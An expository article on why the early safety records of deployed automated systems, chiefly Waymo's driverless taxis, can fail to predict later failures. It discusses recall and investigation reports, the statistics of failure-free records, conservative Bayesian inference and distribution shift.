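# How failures of deployed automated systems reveal the limits of generalising from early performance

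## What an early record is and how failures are investigated

Companies and regulators decide how far to trust an automated system largely by its record so far. Driverless taxis, search engines that write their own answers and programs that trade shares all go through testing and then a first period of real use, and people infer from those months or years how the systems will behave afterwards. They are often right, but sometimes a system with a long and good record fails in a way that nothing in the record suggested.

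Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is a recent example. Waymo (2026) reported that over more than 220 million miles to the end of March 2026, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. In April and May, at least 13 Waymo cars drove into construction zones on freeways, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo updated the software in June. Three more cars entered a closed stretch of freeway in November, and California then barred the company from the state's freeways, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

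### The terms

An early record is a system's observed performance in testing and the first period of use, from which people infer its later performance. "Early" is relative to what comes after, so 220 million miles is early for a company that plans to drive billions.

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as a mile, a trip, a query or an order. Observers cannot see the rate directly, so they estimate it as *k*/*n* after seeing *k* failures in *n* units of use. Waymo reports on its public data page a rate of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles through December 2025, compared with 3.90 for human drivers. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles by then, so the rate corresponds to about 121 crashes.

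An estimated crash rate depends on whether people count crashes or crashed vehicles. In an example on Waymo's page, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash or two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, so the second method doubles the rate. For the whole United States in 2022, the two methods give 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

Ground truth, the correct answer or true outcome used to check a system's output, often arrives late. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case from January 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, and its software sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, about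 whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Investigators had video of the scene. If they had only a log of the question and answer, the car would seem to have acted correctly.

Waymo's cars run on an automated driving system, which is software and sensors that do all the driving within set conditions. Those conditions (the roads, the weather, the speeds) make up the system's operating domain, which the operator can change quickly. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on the same day it removed more times and places with a raised risk of flooding from what it calls the "approved scope of operation".

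Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in which a system was trained or tested and the mix it now encounters. It can happen when an operator widens the operating domain, but also when the domain stays the same. For example, a taxi fleet that covers the same streets all year encounters few school buses in July and many in September.

### The inference and what it assumes

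If a system failed *k* times in *n* units of use, generalising from that record means expecting it to keep failing at a rate of about *k*/*n*. When *k* is zero, this is the everyday inference that a system will keep working because it has worked so far. The conclusion needs at least seven premises in addition to the record.

1. There were enough trials. Waymo's rate for serious-injury crashes, 0.02 per million miles, rests on about three crashes in 170.7 million miles, and so few events are compatible with a fair range of true rates.
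2. The conditions stay the same. The cities behind Waymo's figures get no appreciable snow, so nobody can read from those figures how the cars would cope with it.
3. The system stays the same. Most of Waymo's safety research pools crashes from every software release, because splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics. That is a reasonable choice, but the pooled rate then describes a series of programs, of which only the latest is on the road.
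4. The measure is honest: it captures the failures that matter, and somebody would have noticed them. A car that passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone adds nothing to a count of crashes.
5. Nobody picked the system for its luck. If 1,024 people each toss a coin ten times, on average one of them will toss ten heads, and that person's next toss is still even odds.
6. The system does not change its surroundings. A trading program that makes money with small orders may push prices against itself when its owner gives it a hundred times as much to invest.
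7. Human supervision stays as it was. Staff who watched every trip during testing may later have many more cars to watch, or may have stopped expecting trouble.

None of these premises has to hold perfectly. Streets change a little every week, and most systems with good records keep performing well. But the record gives little indication of how far conditions can depart from a premise before the failure rate changes, and some departures are much easier to notice than others. An operator knows when it changed its software but may not notice that the mix of situations has drifted or that its staff have grown less attentive.

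### Who writes the accounts of failures

Most of what outsiders know about such failures comes from a few types of document, written for different purposes. The Waymo school bus incidents are convenient for comparing them because several bodies examined the same events.

The first account of a failure usually comes from the manufacturer. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with NHTSA, and if the defect is in software, the remedy is normally an update. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the defect to an August 2025 software release, after which cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again too soon. It listed 3,067 affected vehicles and 12 traffic citations, reported no collisions, and said every car had the corrected software by 17 November 2025. Outsiders could hardly have assembled this account,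 because only the company knows which software version ran on which car.

The explanation of the cause, however, is in the company's words. Waymo wrote that its software had determined that the vehicle might be blocking the bus and then "reasoned that it should proceed". This describes the behaviour, but a reader cannot check it. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause empty, as it did in the freeway filing, where the description of the defect gives two explanations joined by "and/or".

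NHTSA's first response to a filing is mostly clerical. In its letter *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA asked Waymo to confirm that the published details matched the company's own records. After the flooding recall, NHTSA demanded an amended report because the company had not yet described a final remedy. A recall report on NHTSA's website is therefore still the manufacturer's account, and NHTSA has not necessarily tested the explanation.

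NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation is responsible for testing it, and can demand information from a company. Its director, Tanya Topka, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and asked whether the company had a software fix and planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall in December 2025 and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Eleven months later NHTSA reopened the matter. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date when Waymo said the remedy was fully in place, Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The recall report may well have been accurate about when the update reached the cars, but NHTSA has yet to reach a finding on whether the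 update worked. Outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate to find out, because NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post on the regulator's filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The post also quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March.

The NTSB works more slowly and has a more ambitious goal, which is to issue a formal statement of probable cause followed by safety recommendations. It publishes preliminary facts early and marks them as subject to change. It also names parties to each investigation, here the Austin school district and Waymo itself, so the company under investigation takes part. Even the preliminary account includes details that do not belong in a defect report, such as the remote agent's wrong answer and the fact that the Waymo car was one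 of six vehicles that passed the bus that morning.

For trading systems, the nearest equivalent is an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. An order sets out facts to show that a firm broke a particular rule, so it covers missing controls in more detail than the reasons the system had worked until then. Many orders are settlements. When the SEC (2013) fined the broker Knight Capital $12 million over a software failure that had cost the firm more than $460 million, Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings. Such an order is strong evidence of what investigators concluded, but weaker evidence of what a court would have found after hearing the firm's defence.

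Companies also publish post-mortems, voluntary accounts of what went wrong and what they changed. No regulator prescribes their form, and the company decides what to leave out. For a search engine that gave bad answers, there is often little other evidence.

Academic re-analyses use data that other people collected. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), for instance, uses the crash reports that every operator of automated driving systems must send to NHTSA. It compares the mix of crash types in those reports with the mix among human drivers. This method requires no mileage figures, so it can include companies that publish none, but it cannot show whether any company's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do.

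Other researchers have used insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than among drivers generally. Claims and crash reports are collected in different ways, so their agreement is good evidence that the low crash rate is real. The evidence is not fully independent, because the reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo. Both sources count only collisions, so neither would have included the school bus incidents.

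### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Investigators know the outcome, and that knowledge changes what looks like a warning. The SEC found that a system inside Knight Capital had sent staff 97 automated emails pointing to the error before the market opened on the day of the failure. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the SEC's announcement does not give the number of similar emails staff received on days when nothing went wrong. Without that number, we cannot tell how much the 97 should have stood out, even if they seem hard to miss in hindsight.

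Waymo's school bus chronology has the same feature in a milder form. It begins with a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September 2025 and then drove on. This "would subsequently be determined to be the first known event" of its kind, but at the time it was a single odd manoeuvre that brought no citation.

A second bias comes from choosing cases by their outcome. Suppose an archive holds 20 systems that all had good early records and then failed. The archive would look the same whether 40 systems with good records had gone into service or 40,000, but the failure rate would be one in two in the first case and one in 2,000 in the second. A collection of failures is therefore well suited to studying how good records mislead people, but not to estimating how often they do.

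Chance and publicity also affect which failures are recorded. NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that it had opened its school bus investigation after a media report of a single incident. A similar lapse on a street without a camera might have gone unrecorded.

Dividing incidents by the amount of use is an obvious correction, but it is difficult to do well. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries it for self-driving cars, using a public database of AI incidents. The raw count rises very slightly over time and the rate per million miles falls, but neither trend is statistically distinguishable from no change. The incidents come from several places and the miles only from California, so the average of 1.67 incidents per million miles is a rough figure at best.

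When an operator publishes both its failures and its mileage, readers can at least check whether its early record held up. Waymo's did, by the company's own calculations. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* recounts that at 7.1 million miles, Waymo's researchers put its rate of injury crashes 80% below the human benchmark. By the end of June 2026, after more than 270 million miles, Waymo put the reduction at 82%. The two benchmarks differ slightly, but a projection from the early figure would have been almost exactly right over a distance about 38 times as long.

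## How much a record without failures can prove

Waymo's early injury figure came from a record that already contained some crashes, but often the only evidence is a period of use without any failures. This is usually the case for systems whose failures would be catastrophic, because nobody wants to wait for failures to count. US aviation guidance, for example, asks for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. A system that only just met this standard would still have about a one in ten chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much a failure-free test can contribute to a claim of such high reliability.

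### The odds of a second clean run

They started with a program that fails at random moments at a constant rate λ. The time *T* to its next failure then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance of running for a time *t* without failing is

P(T > t | λ) = e^(−λt).

A program that fails once per 1,000 hours on average therefore has a 37% chance of getting through any given 1,000 hours.

Nobody knows the failure rate λ, so an observer describes their beliefs about it with a probability distribution, called the prior. Littlewood and Strigini used a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(*a*−1) e^(−*b*λ). Its mean is *a*/*b*, so this prior is a little like having already seen *a* failures in *b* hours.

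For a given λ, the probability that the program runs for *t*₀ hours without failing is e^(−λt₀). After such a run, the observer applies Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior by this probability to get a density proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−(b + t₀)λ). This is again a gamma distribution, with *b* + *t*₀ in place of *b*, so the run adds *t*₀ hours and no failures to the imaginary observation.

To forecast the next stretch, the observer averages e^(−λt) over these updated beliefs. Multiplying a gamma density by e^(−λt) only adds *t* to its second parameter, so the average is a ratio of two normalising constants:

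P(T > t | no failures in t₀) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

An observer who knows nothing in advance might want to set *a* and *b* close to zero. With no failures in the data, this produces a distribution whose total probability is infinite, and it yields no forecast. Littlewood and Strigini instead treated every rate as equally plausible beforehand, which amounts to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The formula becomes

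P(T > t | no failures in t₀) = t₀ / (t + t₀).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance of no failure is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing is as likely as not to run for another 1,000. The same is true of a year or a billion miles. The program's chance of running without failure is 91% for the next 100 hours and 9% for the next 10,000. A clean record is therefore a good guide to a much shorter period but not to a much longer one, which is a problem for an operator that plans to make its fleet ten times as large.

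Statisticians who avoid priors ask which failure rates would make the clean record unlikely. If each of *n* trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0. Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper limit.

The two methods agree. With the flat prior, the updated density for the rate λ is *t*₀ e^(−λ*t*₀), and 95% of it lies below 3.0/*t*₀. The one-half chance of a second clean run is an average over all possible rates, weighted by this density, whereas the 5% chance applies to a system exactly at the upper limit. Under this density, the chance of a second clean run is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is one half and there is a 5% probability that it is below 5%.

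An observer with real knowledge of the system can claim more, but little of the extra confidence comes from the test. Littlewood and Strigini looked for priors under which a thousand hours of testing without failure would justify claiming an even chance of lasting a million hours. One of them has *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837. Before the test, somebody with this prior would have given the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The thousand hours without failure would have raised this to 50%.

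The obvious basis for a strong prior belief is the developer's earlier work. If all *n* of a team's previous products met the requirement, and we know nothing else, the estimated chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still an estimated one-in-twelve chance that the next product won't meet the requirement. Very reliable complex software does exist. The Bell system's telephone switches reportedly kept to their limit of three minutes of downtime a year, based on the operation of many copies over a long time, but there was later a large outage on 15 January 1990.

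### Why each improvement takes longer to earn

Most programs fail in testing, and their developers fix them and continue testing. Littlewood and Strigini tracked this process in a command and control system. After each batch of failures, they used a statistical model to estimate how long the program would run before failing again.

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
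|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

From the first row to the last, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold while the mean time to failure less than quadrupled. Each extra unit of mean time to failure took 43 units of running time between the 40th and 50th failures, and 113 between the 120th and 130th.

The likely reason is that some faults cause failures more often than others. Those faults tend to appear early, and the developers remove them. The remaining faults appear rarely, so they take longer to find, and removing one helps less. In some large systems that an IBM researcher studied in the 1980s, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. No test of a single copy would find many of those. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the developers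 need a new run without failures after every change.

### The miles that RAND asked for

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used the classical bound to examine whether a company could prove its driverless cars safe by test-driving them before release. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher.

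They also considered fleets that do have crashes, as any real fleet will, and less serious outcomes than death.

| What the miles must show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
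| Rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row assumes that the cars really are 20% better, and allows a one-in-five chance that the test fails to detect it. If they were only 5% better on deaths, the required distance would be 215 billion miles. All the comparisons with people treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known, although it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles as recently as 1994. The human rate also covers every type of road in the country.

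Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph, which would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. That fleet was a generous assumption at the time, when Google's project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that nobody could drive enough miles before release still stands, but they did not foresee how many miles a company would drive after release. By Waymo's count, its cars were covering more than 4 million miles a week by early 2026, nearly ten times as many as the imagined fleet would.

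### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo's data page lists 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. At its weekly pace, the company must have passed RAND's 275 million miles in July.

Waymo's first million rider-only miles revealed little about its injury rate. In *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues reported no injuries over that distance, and two collisions serious enough to match a federal database of tow-away crashes. By the 3/*n* rule, no injury crashes in a million miles is compatible with any rate up to three per million, which is about the rate for human drivers. We now know that Waymo's rate is closer to 0.67 per million, and a fleet with that rate has a 51% chance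 of driving a million miles without an injury crash. Similarly, Waymo had no bodily-injury insurance claims in its first 3.8 million miles, but had some by 25.3 million.

The first informative estimate came at 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023) reported 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's vehicles, against 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on only four crashes, and the 95% interval for a count of four runs from about 0.15 to 1.4 per million miles, the top of which is still only half the human rate.

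The table gives the reductions relative to human drivers that Waymo has calculated since then. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* covers the figures at 21 and 44 million miles, which are for Phoenix and San Francisco only.

| Driverless miles | Crashes with any injury | Crashes with an airbag deployment | Crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
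| 7.1 million | 80% | – | – |
| 21 million | – | 84% | – |
| 44 million | 81% | 83% | – |
| 170.7 million | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| 220 million | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 271.3 million | 82% | 82% | 95% |

The airbag figures held as steady as the injury figures through several years of new software and new streets, so early performance clearly generalised here. The biggest change in the injury figure came before any of the later miles, when the final version of the study put the reduction at 80%, down from the 85% that Waymo (2023) first announced.

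The estimated reduction in injuries has stayed steady partly because the benchmark changed. Waymo's injury rate has risen from 0.6 to 0.67 per million miles, while the human rate it uses for comparison has risen from 2.80 to 3.77. The service has moved into new areas, and Waymo now gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Against the original benchmark, today's rate would be a 76% reduction, which is still very close to the first estimate, given that that estimate was based on four crashes.

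The serious-injury figure is still based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from 85% to 99%. Waymo also uses police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown if the report has not arrived, so the count may change in later editions.

The reduction varies a good deal by type of crash, a breakdown that Waymo's study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) introduced. By June 2026 the cars had been in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and in two that involved no other road user, where human drivers would have had 72. They had been in 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers, and these now make up nearly half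 of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them a person probably drove into the Waymo car.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed every crash report that operators of driverless cars had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Operators had to report even contacts that few drivers would mention, such as scraping the underside of the car on the way into a parking lot, so the researchers judged from each account whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver.

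Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes it is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers. The overall reduction of 68% is close to the 64% that Teoh and Kidd found for Google's test cars in 2017, and the newer study concludes that Waymo maintained its level of safety as it expanded. The study still depends on Waymo for its mileage data, and no other company publishes its own mileage in enough detail.

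Small groups of crashes gave much less certain results. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but that was based on only three cases, and the interval ran from 62% below the human rate to 269% above it. Waymo later counted nine cyclist crashes with injuries, where the benchmark predicts 65.

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, while the IIHS data imply 76% fewer. For crashes of all severities, the IIHS reduction is only 35%, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested may reflect inconsistent standards for which crashes are reported to the police. Waymo puts the human rate in the city at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS puts it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the roughly one in three injury crashes that go unreported, and gives more weight to dense streets, where crashes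 are more common. Both choices are defensible, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the result.

Early results also showed a difference between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the first million or so driverless miles that Waymo reported to California's regulator with about 750,000 from Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors. Waymo's cars crashed less often than human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, and Cruise's considerably more often. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

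### Deaths, and other objections to the comparison

The record proves much less about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so Waymo would have had about 1.1 at their rate. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had no fatal crashes over that distance one time in three. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

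Over 271 million miles, the same human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo considers its mileage still too low to test deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries. As indirect evidence, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with a Waymo car in place of one of the vehicles. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Only more miles can show whether this simulated performance carries over to real deaths.

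Some critics object that the human benchmark includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so beating it does not make a car as safe as a sober and attentive driver. Waymo compares its software with a model of such a driver in internal tests, but nobody can calculate the actual crash rate of attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The average driver is a sensible benchmark for a city deciding whether to allow the service, since it reflects the drivers already on its streets.

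Another objection is that Waymo's cars are often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

Insurers want more detail before they change their prices. Their trade association, NAMIC, asked for credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). IIHS president David Harkey accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion (IIHS, 2026, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than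 people*). In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026), Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything.

### Why a low average leaves room for a rare fault

A car's crash rate is the sum of the contributions from every situation it meets. If a situation occurs *w* times per mile and the car crashes in it with probability *p*, it adds *w* × *p* to the rate. When *w* is small enough, *p* can be as high as 1 without visibly changing the total.

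Suppose Waymo's cars encounter an odd road layout once per million miles, mishandle it every time, and injure somebody in one of every hundred such errors. Over 271 million miles, this fault would cause 271 errors and about three injury crashes. Waymo's injury-crash rate would rise by only 0.01 per million miles, and nobody would notice three extra crashes in a total of more than 180. To put a limit on *p*, the chance of failure per encounter, somebody has to count encounters with that layout, because miles without it provide no evidence about *p*. If the cars had handled all 271 encounters correctly, the 3/*n* rule would put the limit at about 1.1%.

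Waymo's crash comparison also leaves out freeways, because its cars have driven relatively few miles on them. The 82% reduction therefore didn't show how safely the cars would handle freeway construction zones like those they drove into in the spring of 2026.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation needs a complete prior, which few engineers can defend. An engineer may be able to defend a single belief, such as being 90% sure that the software meets its design target. Many priors are compatible with that belief. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the lowest confidence that any of them gives after updating on the evidence.

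Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car's rate of fatal failures is at most one per billion miles, and wants to claim that the rate is at most one per 100 million. The least favourable prior places the 90% at one per billion, the worst rate consistent with that belief. It places the other 10% just above one per 100 million, where the claim is false but a clean record is still fairly likely. After 100 million miles without a failure, the assessor can be at least 96% confident in the claim, and after 300 million at least 99%. An assessor who was only 50% sure at the start would reach 71% and 94%.

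A clean record can raise the guaranteed confidence only if the target is stricter than the claim. If the assessor is 90% sure that the rate is at most one per 100 million miles and has no belief about any lower rate, the least favourable prior puts all its weight just either side of that figure. A clean record is then equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however far the car drives.

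The method also needs a log with enough detail about the failures that occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined a safety monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. A detailed log has a count for each type of failure, and a coarse log has only the total. They extended conservative Bayesian inference to both kinds of log and found that a coarse one can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

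A log that counts failures without recording their type can mislead, even if the analyst starts from a cautious prior. Suppose a good monitor intervenes needlessly once in 10,000 decisions and misses a danger once in a million, while a bad one makes each mistake once in 10,000. In 50,000 decisions, the good monitor should fail about five times and the bad one about ten. A log that shows only that there were four failures raises the odds that the monitor is good about ninefold. If two of the four were missed dangers, as in an example log that Salako and Muhammad describe, a log that includes this detail lowers the odds about seventyfold instead, because a good monitor would hardly ever miss two.

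Even a detailed log is only as reliable as its labels. When the monitor intervenes and the car brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts must simulate it before labelling the intervention right or wrong. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that these labels are correct.

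## Why a good record may not carry over to new conditions

A failure rate is an average over everything a system encounters, so it depends on the mix of situations as well as on the system. Suppose an operator sorts its cars' miles into kinds, such as city streets by day and freeways at night. If kind *i* makes up a share *s*ᵢ of all miles, and the cars fail on those miles at a rate *f*ᵢ, the overall failure rate is

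F = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₘfₘ.

An early record gives an estimate of *F* for the mix of conditions the cars drove in at the time. To predict *F* for another mix, the operator needs the separate rate for each condition. The operator can't work these out from *F* alone, because many different sets of rates would produce the same *F*.

### How a small change in the mix can matter

A hypothetical car fails once in every 10 million ordinary miles and once in every 1,000 hard miles. The table gives its expected failures over a billion miles.

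| Share of hard miles | Failures on ordinary miles | Failures on hard miles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 99 | 10,000 | 10,099 |

If the share of hard miles grows from 0.01% to 1%, the car fails about fifty times as often, even though the car is the same. A passenger might not notice that conditions had changed, because 99 of every 100 miles would still be ordinary.

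Suppose a second car averages two failures per 10 million miles on every kind of road. When 0.01% of miles are hard, both cars average 200 failures per billion miles, so nobody could tell them apart by their totals, however far they drove. If the share of hard miles rises to 1%, the second car still averages 200 failures per billion miles, but the first averages about 10,100.

If situations are either easy or hard, the change in the overall failure rate equals the change in the share of hard situations multiplied by the difference between the two failure rates. A system that performs about equally well in both can therefore face a very different mix without failing much more often. This may partly explain why Waymo's reduction in injury crashes held steady as the company entered new cities. A change in the mix can also lower the overall failure rate, for instance if an operator moves its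 cars to easier streets.

Extra testing is most useful on hard miles. If 0.01% of miles are hard, a hundred million miles include 10,000 hard ones, on which the first car should fail about ten times. A test team could learn as much about hard miles by driving only 10,000 of them. But the team would have to know which miles are hard, and operators often learn that from failures.

### Changed mixes, changed answers and new situations

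So far each kind of situation has kept its own failure rate and only the shares have moved. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift, and old data remain directly useful when it happens. The operator counts failures separately for each kind, finding *k*ᵢ failures in *n*ᵢ miles, and combines the estimates using the new shares *s*′ᵢ:

F_new ≈ s′₁k₁/n₁ + s′₂k₂/n₂ + … + s′ₘkₘ/nₘ.

Reweighting adjusts a system's record to reflect how common each condition is in the new setting. If hard miles become a hundred times as common, each failure recorded on a hard mile counts a hundred times as much.

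Reweighting cannot make up for having too little data. Suppose the first car drove 10 million test miles, of which 1,000 were hard. The expected number of failures on those 1,000 miles is one, but there is a 37% chance of none. With none, the reweighted estimate would be about one failure in 10 million miles, a hundredth of the true rate when 1% of miles are hard. The 3/*n* rule is more cautious. It gives a failure rate of up to 0.3% per hard mile after 1,000 hard miles without a failure, or up to about 300 failures in 10 million miles if 1% of them are hard.

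Sometimes the situations stay the same but the right answer changes. People ask a search engine who governs a country in the same words before and after an election, but last month's correct answer may now be wrong. Reweighting the old data does not help, because the old answer is marked as correct in that data, so the operator needs fresh ground truth.

If a situation never came up in the old conditions, *n*ᵢ is zero and there is nothing to reweight. The operating domain may have excluded the situation, or the situation may be new to everyone. A combination of familiar parts can also be new. One of two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 came after a collision at an intersection. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked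 the officer from view. Waymo's cars had presumably met many traffic officers and many blocked views by then, but far fewer officers who disappeared from view while directing traffic.

Whether a situation counts as new depends on how finely operators sort situations into kinds. If all lane closures count as one kind, the old failure rate seems to cover a closure with an odd arrangement of cones. If every arrangement is its own kind, nearly every closure is new and the old data are of no use for predicting failures there. Operators have to choose something in between, usually before they know which details matter.

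### How much the old evidence is worth

An operator that moves into new conditions would like some credit for its earlier record. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work out how much credit an assessor can safely give. They write that existing practice often either counts the old evidence in full, which risks overconfidence, or discards it all, which makes operators pay for a lot of new testing.

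One example is a self-driving car that stays in the same city with the same software, first through autumn and winter and then through spring and summer. An assessor divides the driving into scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic scenes, and describes each season by how often each scenario occurs. Rain, glare and darkness can occur in both seasons but are more common in winter. The car has an unknown probability of failing per scenario in winter and another in summer. The assessor wants to claim that the summer probability is at most one in 1,000.

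The assessor starts with partial beliefs. They are 80% sure that the winter probability is at most one in 10,000, 80% sure that the same is true of the summer probability, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The last belief is based on the share of adverse scenarios, which in the example falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. The method then applies conservative Bayesian inference to these beliefs and the test results.

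Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter, the old conditions, can replace about 120 failure-free scenarios in summer, the new ones. Further winter evidence adds less and less, and confidence levels off at a value that depends on the assessor's initial beliefs. In their example, there is a 10% chance that summer is worse than winter, in which case a failure-free winter gives little assurance about summer.

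The paper omits the proof, so its exact numbers are uncertain, but one of them is easy to check by hand. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the least favourable prior places 80% of the belief at a failure rate of one in 10,000 and the other 20% just above one in 1,000. The chance of a clean run of 200 is 98% at the lower rate and 82% at the higher, so the assessor's confidence rises from 80% to about 83%. The paper gives 84%, a small difference, but a reason to treat the figure of 120 as approximate.

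The more serious limitation is the assumption that the new conditions are probably no worse than the old. An assessor can defend this for a car going from winter into summer, but it is much harder to defend for the changes that worry people most, such as going from summer into winter or from city streets onto freeways.

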